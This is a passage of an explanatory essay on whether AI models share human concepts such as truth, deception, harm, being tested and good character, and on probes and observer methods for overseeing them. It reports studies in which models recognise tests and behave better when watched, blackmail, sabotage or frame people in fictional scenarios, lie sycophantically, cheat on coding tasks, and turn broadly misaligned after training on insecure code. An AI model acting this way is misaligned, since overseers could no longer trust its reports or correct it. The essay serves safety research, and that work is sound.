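These repairs use human judgement as the standard. In chess, a machine can be much better than any person, so a difference between its concepts and ours may come from a gap in our understanding rather than an error in the machine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network.

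Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. For each concept they compared the network's activity $z_t^+$ along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with its activity $z_t^-$ along a worse line, and solved

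$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t$$

The result is a direction $v$ along which the chosen line always scores at least as high as the alternatives. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps the direction simple. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that strengthening such a direction in the network made its moves fit the concept better, so the network appears to use the direction.

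The team then kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves could learn it from examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because activity from human games could reconstruct those concepts' directions just as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

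| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study tested only four players, with a handful of puzzles per concept, so it is only a proof of concept. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out.

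In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated to e3. That weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth less. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination was new. A grandmaster called another plan from the same concept "not natural".

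These concepts are therefore better described as "unfamiliar" than "alien". But the method could hardly have found an alien concept, since it kept only those that a single direction could express and that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The novelty filter also used AlphaZero's own network to represent the human games, so it measured what those games contain rather than what their players understand. And Schut and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A grandmaster who went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four may have learned AlphaZero's distinction or a different one that leads to some of the same moves.

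### What agreement on ordinary cases is worth

The value of agreement as evidence depends on which other concepts it rules out. Suppose a network might be using a rival cue that matches the human concept in 99 of every 100 ordinary cases. Agreement on 100 ordinary cases is then only about 2.7 times as likely if the network has the human concept as if it uses the cue, because $1/0.99^{100}\approx2.7$. Agreement on a single unusual case where the cue would be wrong nine times out of ten is stronger evidence, because it is 10 times as likely if the network has the human concept. If the cue never fails on ordinary cases, as with the frog's small dark moving things in a pond, no number of ordinary cases can show which one the network uses.

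Agreement on ordinary cases is good evidence that two systems will agree on more cases of the same kind, but weak evidence that they share a concept. Disagreement on strange cases doesn't show that they share nothing. A gull that prefers a giant dummy egg can still hatch its own eggs, and a classifier whose metamers people can't recognise still sorts photographs well. Their concepts match ours over a limited range, which may be enough if they only encounter cases within it.

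Attackers push networks outside the conditions that formed their concepts, and so can any process that searches hard for whatever scores highest on a learned concept, including a concept of "good". The best test of whether a shared concept holds there is to search deliberately for disagreements, but finding few may only mean that the search was weak. On a ten-category test, standard attacks reduced accuracy only about a third as much as stronger ones did.

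## Which concepts needed for oversight a model has reason to learn

To search for cases where a model's concept differs from ours, overseers need to think of another distinction that would have earned the model nearly as much reward in training. Even people who want the same thing can use different concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of young children, who think that a tall, thin glass holds more liquid than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. A child and an adult may both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about who has more.

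After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to imitate examples of a helpful assistant. They also reward replies that people rate highly and results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. The table lists what we would expect for five concepts based on these objectives alone.

| Concept | Training that gives a reason to represent it | Close substitute |
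|---|---|---|
| Truth | Predicting text; automatic rewards, where a program can check the answer | What the writer or rater believes |
| Deception | Predicting text about people who deceive each other | A false sentence, an instruction to lie, or a role |
| Harm | Predicting text; imitating refusals; ratings | Whatever usually calls for a refusal |
| Being tested | Predicting text about tests; automatic rewards, if recognising a test helps to pass it | An artificial or fictional situation |
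| Good character | Predicting what a character will do next; imitation; ratings | How the assistant behaves in ordinary chats |

### Truth

Most people who write manuals and encyclopedias try to state facts, so knowing the facts helps a model predict their next word. But the training text also includes horoscopes and old medical books that recommend bleeding the patient. In those texts, the writer's beliefs predict the next word better than the truth does. Predicting text therefore gives a model reason to represent both what is true and what various people believe. Training on human ratings adds a reason to use what people believe, because raters can only reward what seems true to them.

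In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center named the resulting problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what will happen there. To train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", its developers use answers from people who watch the vault's camera.

| What happens | Camera shows | True answer | Viewer's answer |
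|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | empty stand | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it before the camera | diamond | no | yes |

A system trained to match viewers' answers about the vault could report what it has worked out, or it could predict what a viewer would believe. Both methods earn full reward when the viewers are right, but only the second does when they are wrong. If viewers are wrong about 20 of 1,000 training examples, a truthful system matches 980 of their answers, while one that predicts their beliefs can match all 1,000. If the 20 mistakes are removed, both methods can match every remaining answer, and the system's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A probe trained on the viewers' answers has the same problem, even if the system represents both the truth and the viewers' beliefs.

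Researchers usually score probes for truth by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. In layers 4 to 10, probes that were nearly perfect on the original statements scored about 0 on the negated ones, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. We would expect this if the early layers represent whether the things in a sentence go together, since "Paris" and "France" go together in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probes worked on both original and negated statements.

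Studies disagree about how well truth probes transfer to new topics and tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several question-answering tasks and found that most failed on the others. It calls most pairs of probe directions nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarity was below 0.5. That threshold is loose, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine below 0.02. The failures to transfer are better evidence that the directions differ across tasks. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may give a probe fewer irrelevant cues to learn.

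*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps reconcile these results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to the five kinds. Probes trained on lies in a setting that inverts the usual expectations scored about 0.28 on the five kinds, well below chance. But a probe trained on all the data at once worked well on every type. So the model has a general direction for truth, but a probe trained on narrow data may find a different direction.

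Transfer between sycophancy and the five kinds of truth was much better in base models than in chat models. This fits the idea that human ratings reward agreement with the user, so training on them teaches a model to treat sycophancy differently from other falsehoods. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the rest of chat training.

None of these tests can rule out the substitute that Christiano and colleagues described, because they all used statements whose truth people already knew.

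### Deception

A model that can keep track of who is deceiving whom can better predict novels, trial reports and accounts of poker games. A deception detector has to separate this concept from simpler things that usually come with it. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, about 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history). A probe trained on one subject scored a perfect 1.0 on the others. This is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on the subject, but the signal could reflect whatever made the model lie, such as an instruction, rather than an intention to mislead.

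Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The test requires cases that researchers can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

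Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The second explanation is simpler, and it becomes more likely if the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. A poker player who bluffs is trying to change an opponent's beliefs, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else.

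Many published test cases may be closer to reflexes than to strategic deception. One team trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Such reflexes and strategic deception may have little in common inside the network, so a detector could work perfectly on one and miss the other.

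Role play causes a second difficulty. Assistants have historically been reluctant to deceive, so researchers often place them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may then be following an instruction to play a dishonest character. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or it may be honestly reporting what the new context has led it to accept.

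Researchers can avoid the question of intent by detecting statements that the model itself believes to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on a model's written reasoning sound for the models of 2025, but perhaps not for later ones. They find similar problems with deliberately training models to deceive and with collecting cases from ordinary use. They recommend changing the prompt in small ways and watching how the model's behaviour changes, though they accept that what current models believe may be underdetermined.

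### Harm

Learning from text about poisons, crimes and accidents gives a model reason to represent harm before it is trained to refuse requests. Later training on example responses and ratings rewards it for refusing harmful requests, but the model could do this by representing "requests to refuse" instead of "harmful requests". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that chat models represent both concepts.

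One study compared a model's activity at the last word of a user's request with its activity at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Requests grouped by whether they were harmful at the first position, and by whether the model would refuse them at the second. A harmful request that the model went on to accept therefore grouped with other harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

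Pushing a model's activity along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse a harmless request, so refusal alone doesn't show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This is good evidence for a separate judgement of harm, but it is less clear what the refusal direction represents. In a discussion of the results, a reader pointed out that "No" was an answer to the question, and the team agreed that the direction may only promote words that usually begin a refusal.

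A model's internal judgement of harm can help detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. On prompts that used persuasion to obtain harmful help, a detector built from a Qwen2 model's own activity was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made to detect harmful content.

Later work found a similar separation between harm and refusal in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the separation across languages in a multilingual model. A probe could identify the language of a prompt with 99.6 per cent accuracy in the first layer but only 40 per cent in layer 11, and the middle layers detected harm in a form that the languages shared.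 Refusal depended on later layers, and the accompanying change in activity was almost at right angles to the harm direction. The model could therefore detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others. We might expect this if a model learns about harm from all its text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples.

Models differ in which concepts they use to decide whether to refuse a request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models. Refusal depended on or correlated with harm specifically in two of them, and drew on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. An overseer therefore can't tell which of these concepts a model used just from knowing that it refuses dangerous requests.

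Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced how features for harm and refusal interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. The harm and refusal features together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

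The model was right about half the time, whereas a model trying to mislead the user could have been wrong nearly every time. It therefore seems more likely that something automatically stops the model from reading the right answer than that the model plans to hide it. Researchers who label every such wrong answer a lie may be testing their lie detectors on something other than lying.

### Being tested

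A model can learn about tests of AI systems from the papers and discussions in its training text. Training with automatic rewards may give it a stronger reason to learn to recognise tests. A programming task made for training usually has a hidden set of checks and an intended solution, and a model that recognises this can use it to earn more reward. Human ratings of ordinary chats provide less reason, since a good reply is usually the same whether or not the chat is a test.

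Larger models seem to represent the distinction between tests and ordinary use more clearly. In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues trained probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the signal grew with model size according to a power law. But test prompts often look unusual, so a probe may partly detect their format. Needham and colleagues, also in 2025, asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

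The effect of training stage is harder to measure from outside a company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that features related to fake or suspicious situations became more active on tests of misbehaviour during the model's later training. The model often recognised that it was in such a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted the representation of being tested from the model's activity. The model then showed misaligned behaviour, which went against its developers' intentions, in about 8 per cent of cases. So its good behaviour in tests partly depended on that representation, though some of the 8 per cent may have come from disturbing other features along the same direction, such as one for fiction.

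Overseers need such methods more for newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can do this could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Good character

To continue a story or an interview, a model has to infer what kind of person is speaking. Someone who cheats at cards in the first chapter is more likely to lie in the second. Predicting text therefore gives a model a reason to represent character traits that affect many kinds of behaviour.

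Work on *emergent misalignment* suggests that later training can act on these traits. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. When users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code had no such effect. The model had evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write insecure code without being asked to.

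Later that year, researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after similar training. They found several features for *personas*, or types of character. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text activated on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

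Another possible cause, suggested by Zhao and colleagues, is that training a model to comply in one area weakens refusal everywhere. Representations of harm differ between types of risk, but the refusal direction is much the same for all of them. Weaker refusal could explain why a model starts to accept dangerous requests, but not why it says unprompted that AI should enslave humans.

If training on a few bad examples can change a model's behaviour so widely, training on good ones might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on what the examples contain. They used fictional scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so in 22 per cent of cases on average. They then trained copies of the model on different material.

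| Further training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The assistant resisted temptation in all the examples behind the second and third rows, so the difference between them comes from the reasons it gave. The advice in the last row was further from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only talked about it. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of this advice gave a similar result to training on 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. Misaligned behaviour rose to 19 per cent when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's account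 of how Claude should behave.

An assistant that resists a temptation in a familiar scenario might have good character or might just avoid scenarios of that type. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on tempting scenarios, almost never blackmailed people, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Training on reasons and advice rules out more of these alternatives to good character. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

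The results also suggest that stories in the original training text influence how models behave. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on how AIs usually behave in fiction. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. All these results measure behaviour, so they are indirect evidence about what the models represent.

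Such good results are far from guaranteed. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues had experimented on older models and picked the techniques that generalised best.

### Is "good" a natural concept?

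Some researchers hope that a capable model trained on human text will learn a concept of "good" that holds far beyond that text. The evidence about personas gives this hope some support. Training on insecure code changed a model's views about humanity, which suggests that the model represents many kinds of bad conduct together. The benefits of the constitution documents and stories also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which might have eroded a fragile concept.

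Others expect the concept to hold only in situations similar to those in human data. Human writers group these kinds of conduct together; villains in fiction, for example, tend to be bad in several ways at once. A model could learn the grouping from them even if nothing outside human life supported it. Moral instincts probably evolved in social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and intelligent insects with a single queen might group conduct differently. One reply is that concepts don't have to follow instincts, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

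Wentworth thinks the things people value, such as trees and other people, are very likely to be natural abstractions. He is less certain that the values themselves are, because they differ so much between distant cultures. If "good" were a natural latent, it should be possible to infer it from any large enough sample of human conduct, and the differences between cultures suggest that it isn't one.

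Which concepts a model learns affects how far people could safely rely on its judgement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) asks whether Claude 3 Opus or a median human would have better values after ideal reflection. He calls it a close decision and would probably choose Claude, yet he remains very worried about future models. Both attitudes make sense if the model's concept of "good" may match ours only in the situations people have seen so far.

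The question would be hard to settle with an experiment. Researchers can check a model's concept of a dog against photographs that people agree about. To check its concept of "good" far from human data, they would need cases such as the fair treatment of a million copies of one AI system, about which people have no settled view. If the model's answer differed from ours, we could not easily tell which concept was wrong. Researchers can still test whether separately trained models, with different texts and different later training, give similar answers in such cases. Widely different answers would be strong evidence against "good" being a natural concept, but similar answers might only reflect the models' shared human sources.

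### Rewarding accurate reports

Developers can also change the objective so that a model has a reason to represent its own conduct accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B by adding a third role alongside the user and the assistant, the *observer*, which answers questions about the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and has access to its internal activity, but the assistant never sees the observer's questions or answers.

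The researchers trained the observer on two kinds of question. In the first, the observer saw a user's message and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. The researchers sampled five replies from the assistant, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used them to write the questions and correct answers. In the second, the assistant had received a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the reply without seeing the instruction.

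This training partly addresses the diamond-in-the-vault problem. The correct answers come from what the assistant did in several samples, so an observer that predicted what a person would believe after reading one conversation would lose reward whenever that person was wrong.

The researchers then tested the observer on behaviours it hadn't trained on: agreeing with users against its own earlier judgement, giving wrong answers when a question seemed dangerous, cheating on programming tasks, making false claims about itself or its actions, and letting its values influence numerical estimates.

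| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| A separate model that interprets the assistant's activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer's advantage was largest on agreement with users and the influence of values. It did about as well as the best alternative on false claims and slightly worse on dangerous questions. The dangerous questions resemble the ones that Goel and colleagues studied. If Qwen's wrong answers to them are also reflexes, the observer's score on these questions measures how well it predicts a reflex.

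Access to the assistant's own weights seems to help, since two larger models trained on the same questions about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But they also scored lower than the more capable model that read the conversations without this training, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models or in how well the training worked on them. The study doesn't show whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has only learned to predict its behaviour. Researchers could test this by changing an internal state in a way that doesn't affect the reply and asking the observer about it.

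Training the observer also made the assistant easier to oversee. When the team asked the retrained assistant directly about its conduct, the mean score rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and every other method improved on average too. The assistant may have learned to report on itself, or its internal activity may have become easier to interpret. The conversations may have become more revealing, but the model that read only the conversations improved least, from 0.828 to 0.848, so that probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

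The observer did worse when it reasoned before answering. Reinforcement learning raised its score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the score of a much larger model that read the conversations. The researchers suspect that stating a single probability loses information that the first method keeps.

The study covers one model, and its cheating test has only 40 examples. It didn't include models that other researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden goals. Since the assistant and the observer share weights, training that gave the assistant bad goals might also corrupt the observer. The team advises developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to get good reports without behaving better.
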